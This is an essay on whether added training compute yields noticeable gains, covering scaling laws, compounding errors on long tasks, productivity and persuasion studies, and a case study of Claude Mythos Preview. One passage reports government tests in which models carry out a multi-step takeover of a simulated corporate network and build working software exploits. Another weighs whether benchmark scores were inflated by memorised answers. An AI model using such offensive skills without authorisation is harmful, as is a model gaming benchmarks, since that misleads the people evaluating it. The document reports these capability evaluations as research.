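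Ord accepts that scaling also produced leaps people could easily see, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But each new model took about 70 times as much compute as the one before, and in any other part of life people would expect 70 times the resources to make a visible difference. Better algorithms don't remove the problem. Epoch AI estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but they don't change the 20th power.

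Ord answers that people don't care about loss itself. A small improvement in loss could be worth a lot of money if it let a model do work it couldn't do before, so real-world effects may grow much faster than accuracy. He offers this as a possibility and doesn't try to measure it.

His argument is also about cost, and it doesn't show that tenfold increases are becoming less effective. By Kaplan's formula, every tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by the same 11 per cent. The reductions get smaller in absolute terms, because each is 11 per cent of a smaller number, but very slowly. Compute would have to grow by a factor of more than ten billion before a tenfold increase lowered loss by only as much as a doubling did at the start. By comparison, GPT-4.5 used about 50,000 times as much compute as GPT-2.

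A later formula gives a different picture. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote loss as

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but E doesn't. It is the irreducible loss, which exists because no predictor can be certain of the next word when the writer could have chosen a different one. If a model's loss is 2.0 and 1.7 of that is irreducible, a fall to 1.9 looks like a 5 per cent gain but removes a third of the error that any model could ever remove.

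Ord thinks this makes scaling look worse, because total loss now falls more slowly than a power law. Whether "10x is the new 2x" is true of loss depends on how fast the reducible part falls. If it falls as compute to the power −0.15, each tenfold increase removes 29 per cent of what is left, so each later increase lowers loss by less. After compute had grown about 1,400 times, a tenfold increase would lower loss only as much as a doubling did at the start. On that assumption, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 lowered loss about as much as a doubling did at a scale between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The slogan would then be true of loss, whereas by Kaplan's formula it is nowhere near true.

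### From loss to what a reader sees

In 2023, Epoch AI proposed a way to turn loss into something closer to what a reader might notice, which it called the direct approach. It starts from an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a person would be to write each token and how likely the model would be. The judge reads a text token by token and tries to decide whether a person wrote it. If a person did, each token adds some evidence for that on average, and the average amount equals the model's reducible loss. To go from even odds to 99 to 1, the judge needs about 4.6 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 99), so

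tokens needed ≈ 4.6 / reducible loss.

With a reducible loss of 0.3, the judge needs about 15 tokens. If each tenfold increase in compute removes 29 per cent of the reducible loss, the judge needs about 22 tokens after the first increase and about 31 after the second. The number grows by 41 per cent each time, so each increase adds more tokens than the last, even though it removes less loss.

Real readers are far from ideal judges, however. A model can keep improving by the ideal judge's standard long after people can only guess whether a person or a model wrote the text, as Clark's readers did with GPT-3.

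The blogger nost (2021) reported a similar experience in *larger language models may disappoint you*. nost ran a bot on Tumblr and moved it to bigger models, from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion, 2.7 billion and then 6.1 billion. The difference after the first move was so slight that nost suspected it was confirmation bias. By the end the bot did seem a little smarter, but nost couldn't name one thing it had learned to do. It just wrote for longer, on average, before it stopped making sense.

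nost thought this followed from the way models learn. The training penalty is heaviest where a model predicts worst, so a bigger model spends its extra capacity on becoming passable at everything it was bad at. People learn some things in stages and expect to see a model suddenly "get it". Instead, a model goes from seeming to understand something 10 per cent of the time to seeming to understand it 11 per cent of the time.

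When bigger models did fail, nost found their failures just as absurd as those of smaller ones. One GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film kills Dumbledore, later has him alive in a hospital wing, and then turns into a film review. nost believed that a detection score of 52 per cent was an average over many ordinary texts and a few like this one. Clark's readers hardly agreed with one another, which doesn't fit that explanation, though their passages may have been too short for a model to become incoherent.

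nost also meant to argue that people are most impressed by whichever model they meet first. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, amazed nost more than any later model did, GPT-3 included. If that is common, enthusiasts will feel that progress is slowing even when it isn't.

In the essay, nost expected that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. That is hard to defend now that models solve long-unsolved mathematics problems, although much of that ability comes from reasoning training. Before publishing the draft, nost added a note that in early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests, scores on two tasks jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

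### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Jumps like these matter here because a new ability is one of the easiest differences for a tester to notice. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well, and called these abilities emergent. If abilities often appear this way, a tenfold increase in compute might make no visible difference on most tasks and a large difference on a few.

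Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often came from the scoring method. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit sum and earns a point only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 60 to 90 per cent, its score rises from 8 to 59 per cent. With partial credit for each correct digit, the same improvement would look gradual.

nost found a case of this with American presidents. OpenAI's researchers had reported that models with about 100 million parameters thought every president was George Washington, while models with 3 billion understood the order. nost gave several sizes of GPT-2 a list of presidents with their dates and looked at how highly each model ranked the correct next name. The small models seldom put it first, but it was often among their ten most likely guesses. They had partly learned the order, and the usual way of asking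 didn't reveal it.

A bigger model may also just be better at working out what the user wants. A researcher known as janus looked at GPT-3's failures to translate from French when the prompt included no examples. Often the model had produced a blank line or repeated the French instead of attempting a translation. Adding examples helped mainly by making it clear that the user wanted a translation. In such cases, part of the apparent jump in translation ability comes from understanding the request better.

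More recently, researchers have tried to predict scores. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 small models and tested them on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which others had claimed to see unpredictable jumps. With the usual multiple-choice format, compute explained only 28 per cent of the variation in the models' loss on the questions. With a format that scored the full text of each option as well as its letter, compute explained 61 per cent, and the highest accuracy hardly changed. An S-shaped curve then predicted accuracy from loss, even for other developers' models that hadn't been used to fit it.

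That hasn't settled the matter for every task, and Held and colleagues cite other researchers who still find erratic results on some. Still, both views can fit an S-shaped curve, in which accuracy barely moves, then climbs quickly, then levels off near the top, while loss falls smoothly. Schaeffer's argument is mainly about whether researchers can predict when an ability will appear. But someone who needs the right total can't use an answer with four correct digits out of five, so for that person the all-or-nothing score is the right one, and the ability does arrive suddenly.

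### Small gains over long tasks

The arithmetic of the five-digit sum applies to any task with many steps, including the work of coding agents. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the longest task that a model completes with a chosen success rate s:

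length ≈ ln(s) / ln(p).

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the task and that the model never corrects itself. Each row of the table has half the error rate of the row above.

| One step right | 10 steps right | 100 steps right | 1,000 steps right | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 43% | under 1% | under 1% | 8 steps |
| 96% | 66% | 2% | under 1% | 17 steps |
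| 98% | 82% | 13% | under 1% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 1% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | under 1% | 138 steps |
| 99.75% | 98% | 78% | 8% | 277 steps |
| 99.875% | 99% | 88% | 29% | 554 steps |

Increasing accuracy per step from 99 to 99.5 per cent affects only one step in 200, but it raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37 to 61 per cent. Halving the error rate again adds 17 percentage points, and halving it a third time adds only 10, but 1,000-step tasks are then just starting to become feasible.

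janus made the same calculation in reply to nost, who had a good question about it. Ordinary writing also takes hundreds of steps, so why doesn't it improve suddenly too? nost's answer was that most words are easy even for a small model, and an odd choice of word doesn't ruin a paragraph. A sudden improvement needs a task that one mistake can spoil, and a model whose error rate is just passing through the critical range.

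The table also makes progress look easier than it is. To raise its step accuracy from 99 to 99.5 per cent, a model has to halve its errors. If errors per step fell only as fast as loss in Kaplan's formula, a tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the tasks a model could finish by about 12 per cent. Compounding explains why a small gain in step accuracy can matter a great deal, but not what produces the gain.

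Errors must have fallen much faster than Kaplan's rate. Sinha and colleagues cite measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, showing that the length of software tasks the best models can complete half the time doubled about every seven months. If compute grew fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, errors falling at Kaplan's rate would have lengthened those tasks by about 4 per cent in seven months. New training methods and better software for agents probably account for much of the difference.

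#### Sinha's experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested whether larger models stay accurate for more turns even when the task requires no extra knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

The researchers tested four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 4 to 27 billion. The five largest were nearly perfect on the first turn, so a one-turn test would barely have distinguished them. Over many turns, the larger models kept the total right for much longer, and the advantage of size didn't seem to shrink. With at most four models per family, the researchers declined to fit a scaling law, which seems wise.

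Within 15 turns, even the best of these models, the largest Qwen3, had the total wrong more often than right. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The models became less accurate as the conversation went on, and Sinha and colleagues tested why by rewriting the earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the model made later, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns if all the earlier answers were correct, but still got worse if some were wrong.

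Greater size therefore helped with long conversations but did not reduce the effect of earlier wrong answers. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, however, they were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many earlier answers were wrong.

In a second test, the models received many words at once and had to give the final total in one reply. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list on which each model was right at least 80 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters handled at most six words. GPT-5 with reasoning handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These results don't follow training compute, since GPT-5 handled a list more than five times as long as Grok 4 did, although Grok 4 probably used more training compute.

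The experiment supports the claim that short tests can hide large differences, and gives weaker support to the claim that more pretraining compute is the best way to produce them. The task is also artificial. Sinha and colleagues point out that a real agent has many possible actions at each step and can often notice and undo a mistake.

### Why short chats level off

Most conversations with a chatbot resemble the cases in the first two columns of the table. The user asks for one thing and reads one answer. Once a model nearly always answers well, a better model has little left to improve.

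In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) compares scaling language models with air travel. In the 1960s people expected airliners to keep getting faster, but supersonic flights across the Atlantic turned out not to be worth the extra cost and noise, and today's planes still resemble the Boeing 747. He asks whether anyone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. According to an Epoch AI analysis he cites, the cost of training the best models is rising about fivefold a year. Raffel suspects that a good-enough model is much smaller than today's largest.

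Raffel also retells Willison's story about asking Claude Fable to fix a small visual fault in an app. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. This is his opinion, and he doesn't measure how many requests have reached this point.

GPT-4o still had room to improve on everyday requests in early 2025. GPT-4.5 won 57 per cent of comparisons with it in OpenAI's tests, so GPT-4o can't have been at the ceiling on more than 86 per cent of those requests. If it had been at the ceiling on 95 per cent, no successor could have won more than 52.5 per cent of comparisons.

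A ceiling like this comes from what people ask for rather than from the model. Arena's voters can barely tell the newest models apart by their text responses, but they can easily tell apart the websites those models build. People also change what they ask for once models become more reliable, as developers did with coding agents.

### What happened when people worked with the models

A few experiments have measured what additional compute does for people, without asking whether they noticed it. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave each of 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no model. The translators completed 1,800 short tasks in total. Experienced translators graded the results, and good grades earned a bonus.

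Translators with no model took about ten minutes per task, and those with a model took just under seven. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time per task by 12.3 per cent, raised grades by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale and increased earnings per minute by 16.1 per cent. On a seven-minute task, 12.3 per cent is about 50 seconds. An employer with hundreds of translators would want that saving, but a translator who used only one model could not have noticed it.

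The benefit also depended on the translator's skill. A tenfold increase in compute cut the time taken by 21.1 per cent for translators who had been slower than average on a test without AI, but by only 4.9 per cent for the faster ones, whose opinion of a new model might carry the most weight.

In a later paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and evaluating contracts with suppliers. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6 per cent less time, but the result wasn't statistically significant. If compute had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 31 per cent of the time. Merali attributes 56 per cent of the yearly gain in speed to compute,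 but that figure is very uncertain because it depends on this estimate.

For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had graders mark the quality of what the models produced on their own. Their grades rose by 0.51 points on the seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. But people working with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without AI.

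| Who did the work | Typical grade out of 7 | Effect of ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3.52 | does not apply |
| Models alone | about 3.3 to above 6 | up 0.51 points |
| People with a model | about 4.35 | no detectable change |

Participants improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. They had good reason to try, since a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, but they apparently couldn't tell when a draft was already better than their edited version. If so, graders could see the effect of scaling in the unedited drafts, but the participants' edits removed it. A company that judged its new model by the reports its employees wrote with it would conclude that the model was no better than the old one.

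For each year of model progress, completion time fell by about 4.8 per cent on tasks with many steps and outside tools, compared with 10.7 per cent on plain analysis, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Sinha's argument implies the opposite pattern. But Merali's participants used a chat window with little access to tools and had to carry out most of the steps themselves, so the experiment couldn't measure how much more reliable the models had become at long tasks.

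In both experiments, Merali fitted straight lines against the logarithm of compute. This gives one average effect per tenfold increase, so it can't show whether the effect shrank as compute grew. The larger models were also mostly newer, so some of the apparent effect of compute probably came from better training methods.

#### Persuasion

Persuasion is closer to a short chat, because each person reads one message. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2024) measured how much messages written by different models changed readers' views on political issues. The smallest model had about 70 million parameters and the largest were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024).

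Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that the persuasiveness of single, fixed messages might soon reach a ceiling. They had to assume a size for the two largest models and chose 300 billion parameters as a cautious minimum. If those models were bigger, persuasiveness rises even more slowly with size at the top of the range than it appears to.

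The survey suggests that beyond a certain model size, better training data or specialised training may improve persuasiveness more than further scaling. The experiment measured model size rather than compute, and it covered only written messages. A model that can answer a reader's objections in conversation has more opportunity to use any extra ability.

### Some subjects improve faster than others

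Averages also conceal large differences between subjects. Held and colleagues used their 255 models to measure whether the gap between two kinds of text closes as compute grows. They divide the error on one kind by the error on the other and fit

relative error = γ × compute^Δβ,

where γ is the gap at the start and Δβ describes how it changes. If Δβ is negative, the first kind of text is catching up.

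Losses on most school and university subjects converged as compute grew. On one set of training data, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced loss on science and mathematics questions from 2.45 to 1.56, and on humanities questions, which include law, from 3.16 to about 1.61. On average, each tenfold increase cut loss by roughly 20 per cent in science and mathematics and 29 per cent in the humanities. A lawyer and a physicist comparing the same two models could therefore reasonably disagree about how much better the larger one was.

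Held and colleagues compared models' performance on English from different countries with their performance on American English. As models grew, some gaps closed and others widened. Models improved faster on the English of countries that had more English speakers online when researchers collected the samples, with a correlation of at least 0.82 on each of the three sets of training data. A user in Sri Lanka might therefore see a different amount of progress from a user in Canada.

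The largest of these models used 10²⁰ FLOP, about 200,000 times less than GPT-4. Models of that scale were still far behind in humanities, and most of the difference in how fast subjects improved may have disappeared long before models reached the size that people argue about. But other subjects may since have become the ones that improve fastest. GPT-4.5's gains over GPT-4o were large on obscure facts and small on programming, so programmers who reported little improvement and quiz enthusiasts who reported plenty could all have been right.

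### No natural unit

All this assumes that we can measure how much behaviour has changed, but noticeable behaviour has no unit. Test scores don't provide one, because a ten-point gain means more near the top, where few failures are left, than in the middle.

In the table of step accuracies, results across the same seven rows level off on 10-step tasks, rise faster and then more slowly on 100-step tasks, and double with each row in the last column. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on the column, so people who disagree about it can both be right.

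The curve's shape also depends on the choice of horizontal axis. Hackenburg's curve is straight on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in model size takes up the same width, but flattens sharply on a linear scale. The researchers describe sharply diminishing returns, which is true per parameter. But the straight line on the logarithmic scale means that every tenfold increase adds the same amount, which contradicts "10x is the new 2x".

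A practical approach is to choose a measure that fits how the model is used. The length of task a model can finish is sensible for someone who hands over whole projects, and it has no upper limit that would force its curve to flatten. Someone who asks short questions is better served by the share of good answers, which must flatten as it approaches 100 per cent.

A developer could also test the slogan "10x is the new 2x" without a unit, because it means only that two differences are equally noticeable. The developer would train a series of models with the same methods and increasing amounts of compute, collect their answers to a random sample of real requests, and show pairs of answers to judges who don't know which model wrote which. The developer would then calculate how many times more compute a model needs before judges prefer its answers 70 per cent of the time. If the result is two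 for small models and ten for large ones, the slogan is true for those judges and requests.

OpenAI's preference tests for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are the closest to a test of this question in large models. GPT-4.5's lower win rates are consistent with diminishing returns from compute, but the two tests used different requests and GPT-4.5 was compared with GPT-4o, which could also explain the lower rates.

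## Did the larger Claude Mythos Preview make the gain obvious again?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose test scores it called a "striking leap" beyond those of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Many people believe Mythos Preview is a much larger model. If so, it is a better test of the three explanations than GPT-4.5 was. Anthropic built the two Claude models within a short time, so its methods probably changed less between them. Both can also reason before they answer, so the larger one wasn't compared with a newer kind of model.

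If a tenfold increase in compute now changes behaviour only as much as a doubling once did, people should have struggled to tell Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6. If clear examples of the difference take months to find, the first users should have reported few and later users many more.

### What is known about its size

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, gives neither a parameter count nor the training compute. Leaked material described a new tier of Anthropic models, called Capybara, that was larger than the Opus models. Forum users have speculated about both numbers, suggesting about 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute and, in one comment, 10 trillion parameters for Mythos and 2 trillion for Opus. The compute figure is roughly what you would get by extending the industry's long-run growth to 2026, so we learn little about this model from it.

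The price also suggests a large model. According to *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public test results from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about four to five times cheaper per token. But Anthropic could have charged more because it was offering the model to only a few customers. Anthropic's later upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP applies only to most of its models, so it may not cover this one. A scale-up is likely, but its size is unknown.

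### What changed in the scores

The table gives some of the system card's scores as percentages. As with GPT-4.5, the last column shows how much less often the new model failed.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026, mathematical proofs | 42.3 | 97.6 | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 80.8 | 93.9 | 68% |
| GraphWalks, tracing links through a very long text | 38.7 | 80.0 | 67% |
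| SWE-bench Pro, harder software faults | 53.4 | 77.8 | 52% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 65.4 | 82.0 | 48% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 91.3 | 94.5 | 37% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions without tools | 40.0 | 56.8 | 28% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 72.7 | 79.6 | 25% |
| MMMLU, general knowledge in many languages | 91.1 | 92.7 | 18% |

OpenAI reported results for GPT-4.5 on three of the same tests, or versions of them. GPT-4.5 had 38 per cent fewer failures than GPT-4o on GPQA and 19 per cent fewer on MMMLU, almost exactly the same reductions as Mythos Preview made over Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.5 cut failures by only 11 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for Mythos Preview. A programmer would therefore have found the second scale-up far more impressive than the first, though someone asking exam questions would have thought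 them about equal. The exam comparison may slightly understate Mythos Preview's gain, because some of the last few questions a model misses probably have faulty answer keys.

The largest gain was in mathematics, but part of it was catching up. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2 per cent on the same proofs, so Opus 4.6 was unusually weak at them.

The SWE-bench Verified score is suspicious for a different reason. In February, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that 59.4 per cent of them were flawed. Some had tests that accepted a solution only if it used a function name the problem never mentioned. *How good is Mythos?* points out that these flawed problems alone make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, so a model should struggle to score above 83.6 per cent without luck or memorised answers. To reach 93.9 per cent, Mythos Preview must have solved more than half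 of the flawed problems.

To check for memorised answers, Anthropic had a model estimate how likely it was that Mythos Preview had memorised the solution to each problem. When Anthropic removed the problems it flagged as likely memorised, the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. *How good is Mythos?* objects that an unreliable detector could clear a model that had memorised everything. The detector also found more signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, although the designers of SWE-bench Pro chose its problems to make memorisation less likely.

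Memorisation can't explain all the gains, however. The mathematics competition took place after the cut-off date for the model's training data. In another test, outside researchers gave both models an unpublished machine-learning problem that they had already solved. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of their five main insights, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The researchers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, build and test those four.

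Some of the improvement is in efficiency, which scores don't show. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, Mythos Preview scored only about three points higher than Opus 4.6's best score, but it used about 226,000 tokens per task, compared with 1.11 million for Opus 4.6. Users would hardly notice a difference in the final answers, but they might notice a shorter wait.

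### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test whose result is easy to recognise. A model has to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, starting with a search for weak points. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. But Opus 4.6 reached 28 steps in its best attempt, so it came close to finishing. If the two models were equally likely to finish, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three successes came from Mythos Preview.

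AISI has since tested a version of Mythos Preview from later in its development and reports that it finished six of ten attempts. By the same calculation, a difference this large from Opus 4.6 would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The later version also finished three of ten attempts at a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before.

These networks had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show how well the models carry out a long series of steps, but don't establish that they could break into a well-defended company.

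The models differed little on shorter tests. UC Today, a trade publication, reports that on AISI's "apprentice" tasks, which test single skills, Mythos Preview succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time and was broadly comparable with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Compounding errors would produce this pattern of a small difference on short tasks and a large one on long tasks.

#### Why people disagreed about the cyber results

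GPT-5.5 came out within about a month of the Mythos announcement and seemed just as good. *How good is Mythos?* combined several cybersecurity tests and put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

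Epoch AI explains most of the difference. Many early comparisons used the older version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also near their ceiling, so a better model couldn't score much higher. By June, researchers had published harder benchmarks that tested whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and Mythos Preview did much better on these.

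This is a modest example of diffusion lag. Partners already had the newer version in April, but outsiders needed about two months and some new tests to see how far ahead it was. But Anthropic's own testers had noticed the gain before the launch, because Opus 4.6 had produced only two working attacks on the Firefox browser in several hundred tries, while Mythos Preview could produce them reliably in a similar test.

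### What Anthropic's staff noticed

Because the public couldn't use Mythos Preview, Anthropic added an experimental section called "Impressions" to the system card. It collects observations from staff in various roles who had used the model for ordinary chats and software work, along with some evidence from outside evaluators. Anthropic also let the model read internal discussions about itself and asked it to describe its habits. Different copies gave similar descriptions, though Anthropic warns that the model tends to tell stories that are too neat.

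Anthropic calls these observations illustrative and doesn't count them as evidence for or against its formal tests, because what people see depends on who is asking and the setting. Another reason for caution is that the staff knew which model they were using and worked for the company that built it. Anthropic also picked examples that were striking or amusing.

Staff said the model behaved more like a collaborator. It offered alternative ideas, backed down less easily when someone disagreed, and sometimes pointed out things researchers had missed. Some liked its dense, technical writing, but others found it hard to follow because it left out background they didn't have.

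When someone brought Mythos Preview an emotional problem, it acknowledged their feelings and asked what kind of support they wanted, while Opus 4.6 tended to go straight to numbered advice under bold headings. OpenAI had used almost the same contrast, in replies to a user who had failed a test, to show how GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4o. Larger models may be better at inferring what people want in such conversations, but it could also be that both companies happened to make the same choice in post-training.

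The software reports describe a more definite gain. Testers could give Mythos Preview a goal and a way to check progress, then leave it to work for many hours, which some said they could never do before. In one case, the model needed a program that didn't exist for the system it was working on, so it downloaded a version made for another system and changed it until it ran.

The model's benefits were less clear when people watched it work step by step. Some found it too slow and got less out of it. Willison had a similar experience with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when a weekend of supervised work didn't show him what the model could do alone. But by the time Anthropic's staff tried Mythos Preview, they already had tools for long unsupervised tasks and were used to relying on them. Anthropic gave them an early version on 24 February and published their impressions six weeks later, so they must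 have found the model's main strength by then.

As the model got better, its mistakes became harder to see. Several engineers said they could now work only as fast as they could check what the model had done. In one session, a user asked the model more than once to fact-check a tutorial it had written, and still found errors afterwards. People may therefore need more time to judge a better model, even when they can see at once that it does more.

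#### The survey of 18 people

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about the model's strengths and weaknesses. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50 per cent chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspects these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with the previous model.

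The respondents said the model was weak at managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking its own work. They also said it was weak in taste, which GPT-4.5's defenders had claimed was that model's main strength.

The survey compared Mythos Preview with a junior employee, so it doesn't show how much better the model was than Opus 4.6. A separate productivity survey has a similar problem. Technical staff estimated on average that they got about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, but earlier models must already have provided some of that benefit.

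The staff's early enthusiasm also faded somewhat. In the first weeks, several people claimed that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or that the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. If clear cases only needed time to emerge, closer inspection should have strengthened the claims. However, Anthropic followed up only on positive claims, so it could not discover contributions that staff had overlooked.

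### Was it ahead of the trend?

Anthropic's main evidence for a jump is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The scores of Anthropic's best models had risen in almost a straight line until Mythos Preview, which scored well above that line.

To measure the bend, Anthropic fitted one line to the earlier models and a second to the later ones, and tried three places to join them. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first. The 4.3 figure comes from joining them at Opus 4.6, so the second line depends on only that model and Mythos Preview.

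One forum analysis used this figure to conclude that Anthropic had made more than eight months of progress in two (4.28 × 2 = 8.6). But the scores on the graph seem to rise by only about 8 points, from 153 to 161, which would have taken about six months at the earlier pace. Anthropic later gave a more direct figure, placing Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead.

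Even that figure is uncertain. Anthropic says that few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make its lead larger or smaller.

#### Whose trend?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, replied that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend". He cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, who had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also noted that outside estimates put the model on trend, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months.

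Both results use the same scores from Anthropic, as a reader who replied to Todd pointed out. They seem to conflict because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier models, while Naam compared it with the best models from every company. The new model was therefore a big step for Anthropic but a much smaller one for the industry, as it also was on the mathematics proofs.

*How good is Mythos?* reached a similar conclusion from public benchmark results. It put Mythos Preview about one month ahead of the industry's trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. With a set of benchmarks it described as better, the lead was two months. Even these small leads may be overstated, because the analysis dated other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement, when almost nobody could use it.

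Comparing Anthropic's models with each other is more useful for seeing what a scale-up looks like than comparing them with the industry trend. That trend includes other companies' larger models, new training methods and better data, so a model can be exactly on trend because its developer scaled it up. An on-trend gain can also be easy to see, because the trend has been steep since late 2024.

#### METR's measurement

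Time horizons should be a good way to see a difference between models on long tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's results on software tasks of different lengths. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Within that range, Mythos Preview could have been slightly worse than Opus 4.6 or able to handle tasks more than four times as long as Opus 4.6 could. METR had too few tasks of that length, and it warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

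Statistical choices add to the uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that most reasonable changes to the method would lower the recent time horizons at 50 per cent success, and that many would raise the horizons at 80 per cent.

The result can't settle the argument about the trend, because METR's "at least 16" hours fits both a doubling time of 4.3 months and a much larger jump. With that doubling time, a model released two months after Opus 4.6 should have reached about 16.6 hours. On the day of the announcement, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted about 16 hours from how other models' general scores relate to their time horizons.

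METR's estimate does count against the most dramatic claims. In an online discussion titled *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one commenter converted the gain on SWE-bench Verified into a time horizon about 5.7 times as long, or 68 hours. The forum analysis that found more than eight months of progress estimated 87 hours. Both figures are above METR's upper limit of 55 hours, though METR tested a weaker version than the one partners received.

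Marcus objected that a 50 per cent success rate is a low standard. Whether it is too low depends on the user. A programmer can run an agent, test the result and discard the failures, so a model that succeeds half the time on a two-day task is valuable. Someone who can't check the work needs a much higher rate, and may see little benefit from a model that succeeds half the time on longer tasks.

### Did more compute cause the jump?

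Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was presumably a smaller model. Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the old trend, which was within the normal variation, while Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it. If Anthropic built the two with similar methods, the most obvious reason for the difference is size.

A forum user later made a similar argument about Anthropic's graphs of how much its own software work had sped up. Anthropic presented the graphs as a sign that AI was accelerating AI research. The user thought they looked more like two flat stretches, with a step between them when a much larger model arrived. If faster coding had been feeding back into better models, the curve should have risen more smoothly. The speed of coding also doesn't determine when new data centres open.

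Others replied that research can make up for a shortage of compute, since better methods have been rapidly reducing the compute needed for a given result. One of them agreed, though, that compute was probably the main reason Mythos was better than Opus.

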